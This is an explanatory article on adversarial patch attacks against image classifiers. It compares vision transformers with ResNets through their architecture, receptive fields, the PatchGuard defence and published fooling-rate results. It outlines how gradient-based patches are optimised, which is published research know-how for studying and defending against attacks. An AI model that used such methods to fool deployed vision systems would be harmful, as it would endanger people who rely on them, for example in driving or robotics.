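# Patch vulnerability of vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

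## How the two kinds of network read an image, and what a patch attack is

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses in order to change a neural network's output. In the best-known demonstration, a printed sticker on a table beside a banana makes an image classifier label the image a toaster. Researchers built the first such patches in 2017 and 2018 against convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. The vision transformer, introduced in 2020, cuts the image into squares and combines information across them differently from a convolutional network, so it may not fail under the same attacks or to the same degree. Whether it is easier to fool with a patch depends largely on how each design processes a local change to its input.

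### An image in a convolutional network

Most of these comparisons use ResNet-50 as the convolutional network. It is the 50-layer version of a design introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel.

The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small block of learned weights. The network slides it across the image, and at each stop it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. Gu (2022), in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, writes the result at position (i, j) as

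H(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_p Σ_q X(c, i+p−1, j+q−1) · k(c, p, q)

where X is the image, k is the filter, c runs over the colour channels, and p and q run over the filter's rows and columns. ResNet-50's first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and moves them two pixels at a time, which gives 64 maps of 112 by 112 numbers. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood and halves the maps to 56 by 56. Further groups of convolutional layers shrink them to 28, 14 and finally 7 positions on a side, while the number of maps grows to 2,048. Each block of layers also adds its own input back onto its output. He and colleagues introduced these shortcuts because very deep stacks without them trained badly.

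The network ends with 49 positions (7 by 7), each with 2,048 numbers. It averages these numbers across the positions, and a last layer turns the 2,048 averages into scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the photograph collection used for most of the results on patches. A softmax, explained below, converts the scores to probabilities.

Each number in such a network depends on a limited part of the image, called its receptive field. The receptive field is 7 by 7 pixels after the first layer and 11 by 11 after pooling, and it grows with each later 3 by 3 filter. Training fixes the filter weights, and the final average counts all 49 positions equally, whatever the image contains.

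### An image in a vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied a design from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer, or ViT, divides the 224 by 224 pixel image into a fixed grid of 196 squares (14 rows of 14), each 16 by 16 pixels. Much of the literature calls these squares "patches", which can be confused with the attacker's patch, so "token" is the safer word for both the square and the vector that represents it.

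A token starts as 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours). A learned linear map, the same for all tokens, turns those numbers into a vector. The model then adds a learned position vector, because nothing else in the design records where in the image the token came from. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no part of the image. The 197 vectors then go through a stack of identical layers (12 in the base-size model). In each layer, self-attention mixes information between tokens, and a small neural network then processes each token separately. Finally, a classifier computes the class scores from the class token's vector alone.

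Self-attention is the part with no counterpart in ResNet. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper on machine translation, defined it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Three learned projections turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information to look for in other tokens, the key represents the features that other tokens' queries are matched against, and the value represents the information passed on to other tokens. The tables Q, K and V hold these vectors, one row per token, and d is the length of a query or key (64 in the base-size ViT). The product QKᵀ is a 197 by 197 table of similarity scores, where the entry in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key.

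Dividing each score by √d gives the attention logit and keeps it in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with d = 64 a typical unscaled score would have a magnitude of about 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores that large push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row. Each row becomes 197 positive attention weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives each token a new vector, the weighted average of all the tokens' values. The base-size model does this in 12 parallel "heads" in every layer, each with its own projections, and combines the results.

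The exponential makes the weights sensitive to differences between the logits. If all 197 logits in a row are equal, each token gets about 0.5% of the weight. Raising one logit by 5 gives its token 43% of the weight, and raising it by 8 gives it 94%. The logits depend on the image, unlike the filters of a convolutional network, so whoever controls the pixels of one token has some influence over how much that token counts for all the others, as well as over the information it passes to them.

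The formula also doesn't depend on distance, so a token in one corner can draw on a token in the opposite corner in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in trained models, some heads in the lowest layers spread their weight over most of the image, while others keep it on nearby tokens.

Most patch experiments use DeiT, a family of vision transformers with the same basic design as the original ViT and a training method that needs only ImageNet. The original ViT needed far larger datasets to beat ResNets. DeiT-S, the small version of DeiT, has about 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50 has about 25 million. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compares these two partly because they are similar in size.

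### What the attacker may do

In most research on adversarial examples, the attacker may change every pixel, but usually by no more than a small amount ε, so that a person sees no difference. In a patch attack, the attacker may change only a small region of the image, but can set the pixels there to any value, and the change may be visible.

Formally, let x be the image, m a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and δ the attacker's pixels. The attacked image is

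x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker looks for the δ that makes the model's loss as large as possible. For a classifier the loss is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right class.

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) gives a typical procedure. The attacker fills a patch at a chosen position with random noise, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels in the patch, moves those pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Each step is 2/255 of the full brightness range, and the paper allows 10,000 steps, enough for any pixel to go from black to white many times. Training a network uses the same kind of gradient, but changes the weights to lower the loss.

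This is a white-box attack, because computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has to build the patch on another model and hope it also works on the target.

An attacker can fit a patch to a single photograph and position, or look for a universal patch that works on photographs the attacker has never seen. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, needed a universal patch because they wanted a sticker that would work in the physical world. At each step, they drew a random training image, pasted in the patch at a random place, size and angle, and adjusted it to raise the average log-probability of a chosen class over all these draws. The convolutional network VGG16 gave "banana" 97% confidence before the resulting toaster sticker was placed on the table and "toaster" 99% afterwards.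 For a black-box test, they trained one patch on four convolutional networks and tried it on a fifth. They also tried the printed sticker on a commercial phone app, where it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

A month later, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, asked how small a patch could be if it only had to work digitally. Their patches covered 2% of the image and stayed off the main object. By their account, Brown and colleagues' universal patch needed about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of cases. Shifting a patch fitted to one image by a single pixel made the network, Inception v3, return to the original class with high confidence. When Karmon and colleagues trained patches across 100 images and random positions, using only valid pixel values, the patches produced the chosen class on 74.1% of attempts with new images.

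The two groups disagreed about why patches work. Brown and colleagues thought that a classifier, which has to give one label to a scene of several things, learns to pick the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by working out which pixels they would have to change to return the patched image to its original class. Much of the required change lay outside the patch, and in some images nearly all of it did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the patch had captured the network's attention. Both groups worked with convolutional networks, which have no attention weights. The idea is more literal in a transformer and easier to check, because its attention weights can be inspected.

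*PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, lists later attacks, including a black-box method that finds patches by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) and versions for object detectors and other systems. But the white-box patch fitted to a single image has become the main tool for comparing architectures, because the patches used in these comparisons are so small. An attack on a vision transformer naturally uses one aligned patch, whose edges coincide with the token grid so that it replaces exactly one token. This patch covers 1/196 of the image, about 0.5%, which is a quarter of the area that Karmon and colleagues used. Gu and colleagues report that universal and black-box patches this small have success rates too low to separate one model from another. Most of the evidence on architectures therefore concerns an attacker who has full access to the model and makes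 a new patch for every image. This evidence measures the worst case and is less informative about physical stickers placed in a scene.

### Two ways to keep score

Gu and colleagues report a fooling rate, where lower is better. They attack the P images that both models under comparison classify correctly, count the Q images that a model then misclassifies, and divide Q by P. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead reports robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. A higher figure means a more robust model, but images the model misclassified before the attack also count against it.

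The two scores can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Take 1,000 test images and two invented models, and for simplicity compute each fooling rate on the images that the model itself got right:

| | Correct before the attack | Made wrong by the attack | Fooling rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 400 | 50% | 40% |
| Model B | 700 | 315 | 45% | 38.5% |

Model A loses a larger share of its correct answers but still has more left, because it began with more. For a simple fooling rate like this, robust accuracy is the accuracy before the attack multiplied by one minus the fooling rate. This formula does not apply directly to Gu and colleagues' rate, which leaves out every image that either model got wrong. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% does not give a fooling rate either, because the result includes images the model misclassifies without an attack.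 For the standard ResNet-50, these are about 24% of ImageNet images.

### Why transformers looked safer in 2021

Within months of the first vision transformers, several groups tested them with the older kind of attack, which slightly changes every pixel. The standard method was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and after each one pulls every pixel back to within ε of its original value. The transformers were often more robust than convolutional networks. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attributed this to transformers learning features with less of the fine, high-frequency texture that such attacks exploit in convolutional networks. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also ranked transformers as more robust, and *Understanding Robustness of Transformers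 for Image Classification* (2021) added that larger models and larger training sets tended to improve robustness.

Under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 0.001, Fu and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 53.70% for DeiT-S and 35.00% for ResNet-50. DeiT-S was only about 3 points more accurate on clean images, so most of the gap comes from the attack.

However, this setting makes both models look more robust than they are. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. At ε = 0.005, just over one such step, both models scored below 3%.

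Some researchers disputed the ranking even for whole-image attacks. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found no advantage for transformers in the white-box setting, where two of its six attacks reduced their accuracy to 0%. Bai and colleagues objected that earlier studies had compared large transformers with small ResNets and had trained them differently. They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on the same data for 100 epochs each and tested them with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that includes two forms of PGD. At ε = 0.001, DeiT-S led by about 4 points, whereas Fu and colleagues had found a lead of about 26 when they ran AutoAttack at the same strength on the officially released models. When Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on adversarial examples and gave ResNet-50 the transformer's smoother activation function, the difference disappeared.

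Shao and colleagues defended the use of downloaded models, arguing that a single training recipe may suit one architecture better than another and that it is fairer to take each model as its designers tuned it. This is a reasonable way to choose between finished products, but it cannot show that attention causes the difference. Bai and colleagues have better evidence on that narrower point. The disagreement was still open in August 2022, when *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) sorted the literature into two camps with conflicting conclusions.

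These whole-image tests don't show how the networks respond to a patch. They spread a tiny change over all 196 tokens, whereas an aligned patch leaves 195 tokens unchanged and gives the attacker full control of the other one. When Gu et al. and Fu et al. ran that attack on DeiT and ResNet models, the transformers, which had been more robust in the whole-image tests, were less robust than the convolutional networks.

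## How far the effect of a patch spreads in each architecture

A patch changes the pixels in one region, but a classifier bases its decision on features computed across the whole image. The transformers' weakness might therefore come from how many of those features a patch can affect, and how strongly. In a convolutional network, both depend on the features' receptive fields.

### Receptive fields in theory and in practice

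Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the size of a receptive field from a network's filter sizes and strides. Their software library, *receptive field*, lists a receptive field of 483 × 483 pixels for the last layer of ResNet-50. The field extends 241 pixels in each direction from its centre and the input image is only 224 pixels wide, so the receptive field of each of the 49 final positions covers the whole image. By this measure, a patch anywhere in the image can affect all 49 positions, and ResNet-50 is no more local than a transformer.

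A receptive field contains every pixel that can affect a unit, however slightly. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's effect as the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel. They call the area where this derivative is more than negligible the effective receptive field, and the full area the theoretical receptive field.

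The effective field is smaller because pixels near the centre have more paths to the unit. In a one-dimensional image with filters three pixels wide, a unit after two layers depends on five pixels, which have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to it. After ten layers it depends on 21 pixels, with 8,953 paths from the middle one and a single path from each end. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has about 80 million paths to the unit, compared with one from each corner of the field.

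For n layers of filters k pixels wide, all with equal weights, Luo and colleagues showed that the influence approaches a bell curve with standard deviation

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With k = 3, going from 10 layers to 40 doubles this spread from 2.6 to 5.2 pixels, while the theoretical field grows from 21 to 81 pixels. The share of the theoretical field that has much effect therefore shrinks as the network gets deeper.

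That derivation assumes a very simple network, but trained networks behave similarly. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label the pixels of street scenes. Its theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective receptive field was only about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 afterwards.

The same reasoning explains why a central pixel reaches more units than a corner pixel. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses the term "projective field" for the set of units that one unit feeds, the reverse of a receptive field. This set is smaller near the image border. When a 3 by 3 filter is applied to an image with a one-pixel border of zeros, an interior pixel contributes to nine of the filter's outputs and a corner pixel to only four. Later layers compound the difference. The units that respond strongly to a central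 pixel also lie on all sides of it, while those that respond strongly to a corner pixel lie in only one quadrant.

The size of the disadvantage for pixels near the border depends on the network's design. *Mind the Pad* (2020) maps the number of paths from each input pixel to the output and finds a strong bias towards the centre in networks with no padding. Padding the border with a mirror image of the adjoining pixels, including the outermost ones, makes the map uniform, but strides and pooling can make it uneven again.

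### Counting the cells that a patch can reach

If the theoretical receptive field is small, it puts a hard limit on the damage. Suppose a patch is p pixels wide, each cell of the final feature map has a receptive field r pixels wide, and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart. A field overlaps the patch only if it starts at one of p + r − 1 consecutive pixels. Since fields start every s pixels, the patch can touch at most

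⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

cells along each axis, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch, a receptive field of 17 and a stride of 8, that is 48/8 = 6, or 6 by 6 cells in all. For ResNet-50, with r = 483 and s = 32, the formula gives 17, more than the 7 cells that exist.

The figures of 17 and 8 are for a BagNet, a type of network from Brendel and Bethge (2019), *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. BagNets replace many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which mix the channels at one position without using neighbouring positions. They have receptive fields of 9, 17 or 33 pixels, and they score the classes separately for each small piece of the image, then average the scores. The correct class was among the top five guesses for 80.5% of ImageNet images with 17-pixel fields and 87.6% with 33-pixel fields. The design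 was meant to make decisions easier to explain, but it also limits how far a patch's effect spreads. BagNet-17 has 26 by 26 cells, so the 32-pixel patch can affect 36 of the 676, about 5%.

Confining a patch's effect to a few cells isn't enough if the network then takes an ordinary average, because a few cells with enormous scores can outweigh all the rest. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) found that this happens in ResNet-50 too. They applied its final classifier separately to each of the 49 positions in the feature map. A patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%, a net change of about 12 positions. The patch still made the final answer wrong for nearly every image, so it didn't need to corrupt most of the feature map. The result also fits the smaller effective receptive field, since in theory the patch could have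 affected all 49 positions.

PatchGuard, their defence, combines a small receptive field with a safer way of adding up scores. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, finds the 6 by 6 window with the highest total and leaves that window out of the sum. Suppose the attacker adds evidence e for a wrong class inside one window, and the untouched cells hold evidence t for that class. The defence removes the window with the most evidence, which holds at least e, so at most t remains. A similar calculation gives the lowest score the attacker can force on the right class. If the right class still wins for every possible window, the prediction is certified, meaning that no patch of that size can change it. Against patches covering 2% of the image, PatchGuard with BagNet-17 classified 54.6% of ImageNet images correctly and certified 26.0%. An undefended ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% correctly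 but has no certified predictions.

### One token against 196 others

In standard self-attention, the theoretical receptive field already covers the whole image after one layer. The softmax weights determine how much of the patch's content reaches other positions.

With equal logits, each of the 197 tokens gets about 0.5% of the weight. If one token's logit is higher than the others by Δ, its weight becomes

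w = e^Δ / (e^Δ + 196)

Solving for Δ gives ln(196w/(1 − w)). A token therefore needs a lead of about 5.3 to get half the weight, and about 9.9 to get 99%. These leads correspond to differences of about 42 and 79 between dot products before the division by √64.

Each row of the attention matrix holds the weights that one token gives to the others. To dominate a whole layer, the token under the patch needs a key that scores far above the other keys against nearly every token's query. If the attacker can find such a key, the patched token's value vector makes up half or more of what those tokens receive, however far they are from the patch. A convolutional layer can't give one position this much influence across the image, because its filters are small and fixed.

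The arithmetic shows what is possible in one attention head, but it leaves out the shortcut that adds each token's old vector back after the attention step, which limits how much a single layer can overwrite. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that shortcuts carry a larger part of the signal in a ViT than in a ResNet. In the first half of the ViT, the class token passes mostly through the shortcuts and changes little, while the image tokens receive a good deal from the attention and MLP branches. The pattern reverses in the second half. A patch therefore has several layers in which to affect the other image tokens before the class token, which the model uses to classify the image, gathers most of its information.

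Raghu and colleagues also measured effective receptive fields, using the same kind of derivative as Luo and colleagues. ResNet's fields were local and grew gradually. ViT's were larger in the early layers and became much more global about halfway through the network, but each unit still depended strongly on its own token. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) describes the same pattern in ViT and DeiT, with the unit's own token standing out and the others contributing a little. On ordinary images, one token therefore has a wide but weak influence. An attacker's patch could have a stronger influence than these measurements show, because it can change the attention weights.

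The difference in spread is easiest to see in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel and the errors show how far the effect reaches. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) put a 200-pixel patch, about 2% of the image, in the middle of street scenes. In their examples, the convolutional networks' errors stay mostly around the patch, while SegFormer, a transformer, mislabels sky and vegetation far from it as "building".

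Wider spread did not always mean more damage, though. Shekhar and colleagues scored each model by mean intersection over union, the average overlap between predicted and true regions. With a patch made for it, SegFormer fell from 0.81 to 0.45, and five of the six convolutional networks lost between 0.04 and 0.13. The sixth, BiSeNetV2, fell from 0.68 to 0.30, slightly more than SegFormer. The study included only one transformer, and one convolutional network did worse than it, so the results support the claim about spread better than any general ranking of the two architectures.

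### Does the position of the patch matter?

If self-attention treats all positions alike, a patch should fool a transformer about equally well anywhere in the image. A patch should work best on a convolutional network when it is near the centre. Gu and colleagues tested this by optimising a new patch at each token position and mapping the fooling rates. The rates were similar across the image for DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small, but for ResNet18 and ResNet50 they were highest in the middle and fell towards the corners.

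ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle, which alone could explain the ResNet pattern. Gu and colleagues therefore attacked ResNet18 on images with the main object in a corner, and the centre was still the most vulnerable area. They also attacked DeiT-tiny on images with the object exactly in the middle, and its vulnerability was still even across the image. They concluded that the architecture causes the difference. More tentatively, they suggested that central pixels affect more of ResNet's units, while each token in a ViT interacts equally with the rest.

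The control rules out the composition of the test images as the main cause, but not the composition of the training images. A ResNet trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs might learn to rely more on the centre because the subject is usually there. But DeiT learned from the same photographs and shows no such preference, so training data alone can't explain the contrast. Training a ResNet on images with their subjects spread evenly would separate the effect of the training data from that of the architecture.

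Placement can still matter for a transformer, despite the even map. In a test on traffic signs, *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) compared patches in the centre, at random places and at places chosen with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions behind a classifier's decision. The Grad-CAM positions worked best, including against ViTs. These patches were 32 or 64 pixels wide and came from a generator network. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, optimised for a long time at each position, which may compensate for a poor location.

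*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) maps the effect of patch position on ResNet-50 much more finely, without that compensation. Kimhi and colleagues pasted ten ready-made patches at positions two pixels apart, running the network more than 100 million times. A 50-pixel patch made to resemble an electric guitar fooled the network on 32% of images when placed at random, but 94% of images had at least one position where it worked. In their example maps, which are for the smaller ResNet-18, most of the worst positions lay on the object. This is compatible with Gu and colleagues' result for corner objects, since a ready-made patch gains from covering the object, while a patch optimised in place depends more on how far its signal can travel. The first release covers only ResNet-50, but Kimhi and colleagues plan maps for ViT and for ConvNeXt,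 a newer convolutional network.

*TAPDreamer* (2026), a study of models that control robots, shows that a model can be vulnerable to patches in several positions even when a patch optimised for one position fails in the others. Patches optimised separately for each of the four corners all reduced the robot's task success to 0%. When the researchers copied the upper-left patch unchanged to the other three corners, success was 93.5% to 95%, about the same as with a random patch.

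### Whether the patch captures attention

Similar fooling rates at every position are consistent with a patch drawing attention wherever it is placed, but don't prove it. For more direct evidence, Gu and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to the output. They compared adversarial patches with natural corruptions such as noise and blur, applied to randomly chosen tokens.

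When corrupted tokens covered the main object, DeiT gave them less attention. When they lay in the background, most attention stayed on the object. Adversarial patches instead attracted attention. Attention rollout doesn't apply to ResNet, so its feature maps were averaged over their channels for comparison, and these changed little in either case. Self-attention can apparently reduce the weight of a damaged token, but an attacker can exploit the same flexibility to increase a token's weight.

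Because rollout and feature maps aren't the same measurement, Gu and colleagues also used one that works for both architectures. They computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel, added up its absolute values over the three colours, and measured how much of the total fell inside the patch. These are the results for a 16-pixel aligned patch and the correct class:

| Model | Share of the gradient inside the patch | Relative to an even share | Attacks with the largest gradient inside the patch |
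|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 1.98% | 3.9 times | 8.3% |
| ResNet50 | 0.42% | 0.8 times | 0.17% |
| DeiT-tiny | 1.04% | 2.0 times | 3.67% |
| ResNet18 | 0.24% | 0.5 times | 0.01% |

An even share of the gradient across the 196 positions is 1/196, or 0.51%. This is a fair baseline even for uneven gradient maps, because the shares in any map average 1/196. The DeiT models are well above it and the ResNets are below it. The gap between the two families remains for the gradient of the wrong class that the model chose (2.21% for DeiT-small and 0.55% for ResNet50) and for patches of 32 pixels.

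The patch accounts for a disproportionate share of DeiT's sensitivity, but about 98% of the gradient lies outside it, as does the most sensitive pixel in more than nine attacks out of ten. Gu and colleagues describe the maps similarly, with the main attention still on the object and part of it drawn to the patch. Later in the paper they write that the attention weight on the attacked token is close to 1 and the others are close to zero, a stronger claim that the gradient shares don't establish.

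They don't refute it either, because a gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, not how much attention a token receives. The derivative of a token's attention weight w with respect to its own logit is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 when the token has half the weight and only about 0.01 when it has 99%. Once a token has nearly all the attention, small changes to its pixels hardly affect its weight, although they still affect the value it passes on. A token could therefore have a very large attention weight but only a modest share of the gradient. Rollout is closer to a measure of attention weights, but it ignores the content of the value vectors. It also merges the layers into one map, so it can't show whether a single weight came near 1 in a particular layer.

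These maps also do not show that the extra attention causes the error. Testing that requires changing the attention and seeing whether the attack gets weaker. Gu and colleagues did this by smoothing the softmax, which made the attack less effective against DeiT.

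## Measured vulnerability of transformers and convolutional networks trained alike

Self-attention lets a patch affect how the model processes the whole image, but we can't infer from this how often the patch changes the model's answer. To measure the effect of the architecture, researchers need a transformer and a convolutional network that differ in little else. Most published models were trained for different lengths of time, on different data and with different augmentation (random changes to the training images), so Gu and colleagues built pairs of models with exactly the same training settings.

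### Why the training has to match

Gu and colleagues were wary of comparisons between ViT and BiT (Big Transfer), a family of ResNets from Google, because BiT uses two techniques that standard ViT and DeiT training does not. Weight standardisation rescales each filter's weights to mean 0 and variance 1. Group normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using the mean and variance of each group of channels in the same image, whereas the usual batch normalisation uses averages stored during training when the model is tested.

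To see whether these techniques matter, Gu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel images in ten classes, and attacked each version with a single patch:

| Version of ResNet18 | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.4% | 35.9% |
| With weight standardisation | 93.6% | 51.3% |
| With group normalisation | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| With both | 93.8% | 71.1% |

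The two techniques together doubled the fooling rate, but clean accuracy did not reflect the increase. Enlarging the input images to 48 or 64 pixels had a smaller effect, with fooling rates of 42.2% and 39.2%. If the CIFAR-10 result holds for larger networks, BiT's normalisation makes it easier to fool, so comparing a ViT with BiT makes the ViT look less vulnerable than it should.

Gu and colleagues don't explain the effect. One possible reason is that group normalisation computes its statistics from the attacked image, so a patch that produces extreme values can change the rescaling everywhere in a feature map. But weight standardisation doesn't let a patch do this, and it raised the fooling rate almost as much.

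For the main comparison they used two pairs of ImageNet models:

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 25 million | 78.79% |
| DeiT-small | 22 million | 79.85% |
| ResNet18 | 12 million | 69.39% |
| DeiT-tiny | 5 million | 72.18% |

ResNet50 and DeiT-small are closely matched. The smaller pair, ResNet18 and DeiT-tiny, is less so, since DeiT-tiny has less than half as many parameters but is almost 3 points more accurate.

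### Fooling rates for one and four patches

The attack is the 10,000-step white-box procedure described earlier, with aligned patches. Gu and colleagues ran it at all 196 token positions on 100 images, which makes 19,600 attacks on each model. They also damaged tokens with natural corruptions, which involve no attacker. These are the fooling rates for the larger pair:

| Change to the image | ResNet50 | DeiT-small |
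|---|---|---|
| 1 adversarial patch | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 4 adversarial patches | 87.2% | 100% |
| 96 naturally corrupted tokens | 18.2% | 7.4% |

A single patch fooled DeiT-small twice as often as it fooled ResNet50. Four patches, which cover only 2% of the image, fooled DeiT-small on every image.

The 19,600 attacks reuse the same 100 images, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Even if every image were either always or never fooled, the standard error would be only about 5 percentage points for each model, far less than the 31-point gap. Averaging over positions doesn't explain the gap either, because DeiT-small's fooling rate was 42% even at its safest position, higher than ResNet50's average.

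Gu and colleagues also tested 15 standard types of natural corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. With almost half of the tokens corrupted, DeiT-small lost 7.4% of its correct answers and ResNet50 lost 18.2%. DeiT had the lower rate at every level of severity, the reverse of the ranking under adversarial patches. This fits the attention maps, in which DeiT gave less attention to corrupted tokens on the object but more to adversarial ones. A test with random noise or blur is therefore a poor substitute for an attack, since choosing between these two models on that basis would have wrongly favored DeiT as the safer against adversarial patches.

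### Attacks with less freedom

Much of the damage depends on the freedom to use any pixel value. Gu and colleagues repeated the attack with changes too small for a person to notice, and varied the width of the attacked square:

| Width of the square | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 11.2% |
| 32 pixels | 20.9% | 38.7% | 26.0% | 46.8% |
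| 112 pixels | 98.3% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 224 pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a one-token patch, DeiT-small's fooling rate drops from 61.5% to 4.1%, and its disadvantage against ResNet50 almost disappears. With a square patch of four tokens, the gap reappears, at about 18 percentage points. With a 224-pixel square, which covers the whole image, all four models fail every time. At this attack strength, the transformers lose the advantage they showed under much weaker whole-image attacks.

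DeiT also did worse when the attacker had to make the model predict a particular wrong class, and successful attacks on it took fewer steps. The main result is therefore less likely to depend on one choice of attack goal or step limit.

### Letting the attacker choose the token

A real attacker wouldn't spread attacks evenly over 196 positions. Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, first looked for the token most likely to matter. They computed the gradient of the loss L for the unmodified image and gave each 16-pixel block b the score

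S(b) = √( Σ (∂L/∂xᵢ)² )

where the sum runs over the pixels xᵢ in the block. The attack takes the K blocks with the highest scores and changes their pixels along the gradient until the label changes, for at most 100 steps.

They ran it on 300 ImageNet images, using published weights from a public model library, and reported robust accuracy:

| Model | No attack | 1 token | 2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
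| ViT | 88.7% | 13.6% | 0.9% |
| DeiT | 85.7% | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| DeiT, distilled | 87.7% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.4% | 19.9% | 4.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 87.0% | 26.6% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 85.7% | 49.5% | 32.2% |

Joshi and colleagues concluded that ResNets outperform transformers by up to about 30 points against a single-token attack. Gu and colleagues found the same ordering, but the 30-point lead comes entirely from ResNet-101. ResNet-50 is only 2.6 points ahead of the ordinary DeiT, which, unlike the distilled version, did not learn from another network's outputs. That lead amounts to about eight of the 300 images and could easily be chance.

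ResNet-101 also beats ResNet-50 by about 30 points, although both are convolutional. Depth may explain some of that gap, but the two models may also have been trained differently, and one of the paper's tables lists the larger network as ResNet-101d, a variant with redesigned early and downsampling layers. The attack differed too, because Joshi and colleagues tuned it for each model, using a step size of 0.2 for ResNet-101 and 0.1 for all the others. Since two convolutional networks can differ this much, it is hard to attribute a gap of the same size between convolutional networks and transformers to architecture.

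Joshi and colleagues' attack turned correct answers into wrong ones on about 77% of images for ResNet-50 and about 80% for DeiT, a much smaller gap than in Gu and colleagues' experiment. This is probably in part because the attacker chooses the token, and so avoids the corners and edges that kept ResNet-50's average low in Gu and colleagues' study. The published algorithm also has no step that keeps pixels within the valid brightness range, so the attack may have used values that no image file could hold. The two networks also lacked matched training, so they might have been unequal for other reasons.

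When Joshi and colleagues limited each pixel to a change of 1/255, the results looked more like Gu and colleagues'. With one token attacked, ResNet-50, DeiT and ViT kept between 67% and 73% accuracy. With five tokens attacked, ResNet-50 kept 31.2%, ViT 15.3% and DeiT 6.3%. But the Wide ResNet, which is also convolutional, kept 11.6%, less than ViT.

### A patch test in which the gap disappeared

Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50 and found no lasting advantage for transformers under whole-image attacks. They also tested both models with the Texture Patch Attack, a black-box method that builds patches from a ready-made dictionary of textures, guided by reinforcement learning. The attack could place four patches covering up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, although both scored about 77% on clean images.

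Bai and colleagues suspected the augmentation. DeiT-S had trained with three strong methods and ResNet-50 with none of them. RandAugment applies random distortions, MixUp blends two whole images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. A network trained with CutMix has therefore already seen many images with a foreign rectangle in them. They retrained ResNet-50 with every combination:

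| Augmentation for ResNet-50 | Accuracy under the patch attack |
|---|---|
| None | 19.7% |
| RandAugment | 24.3% |
| MixUp | 31.5% |
| RandAugment and MixUp | 31.7% |
| MixUp and CutMix | 39.8% |
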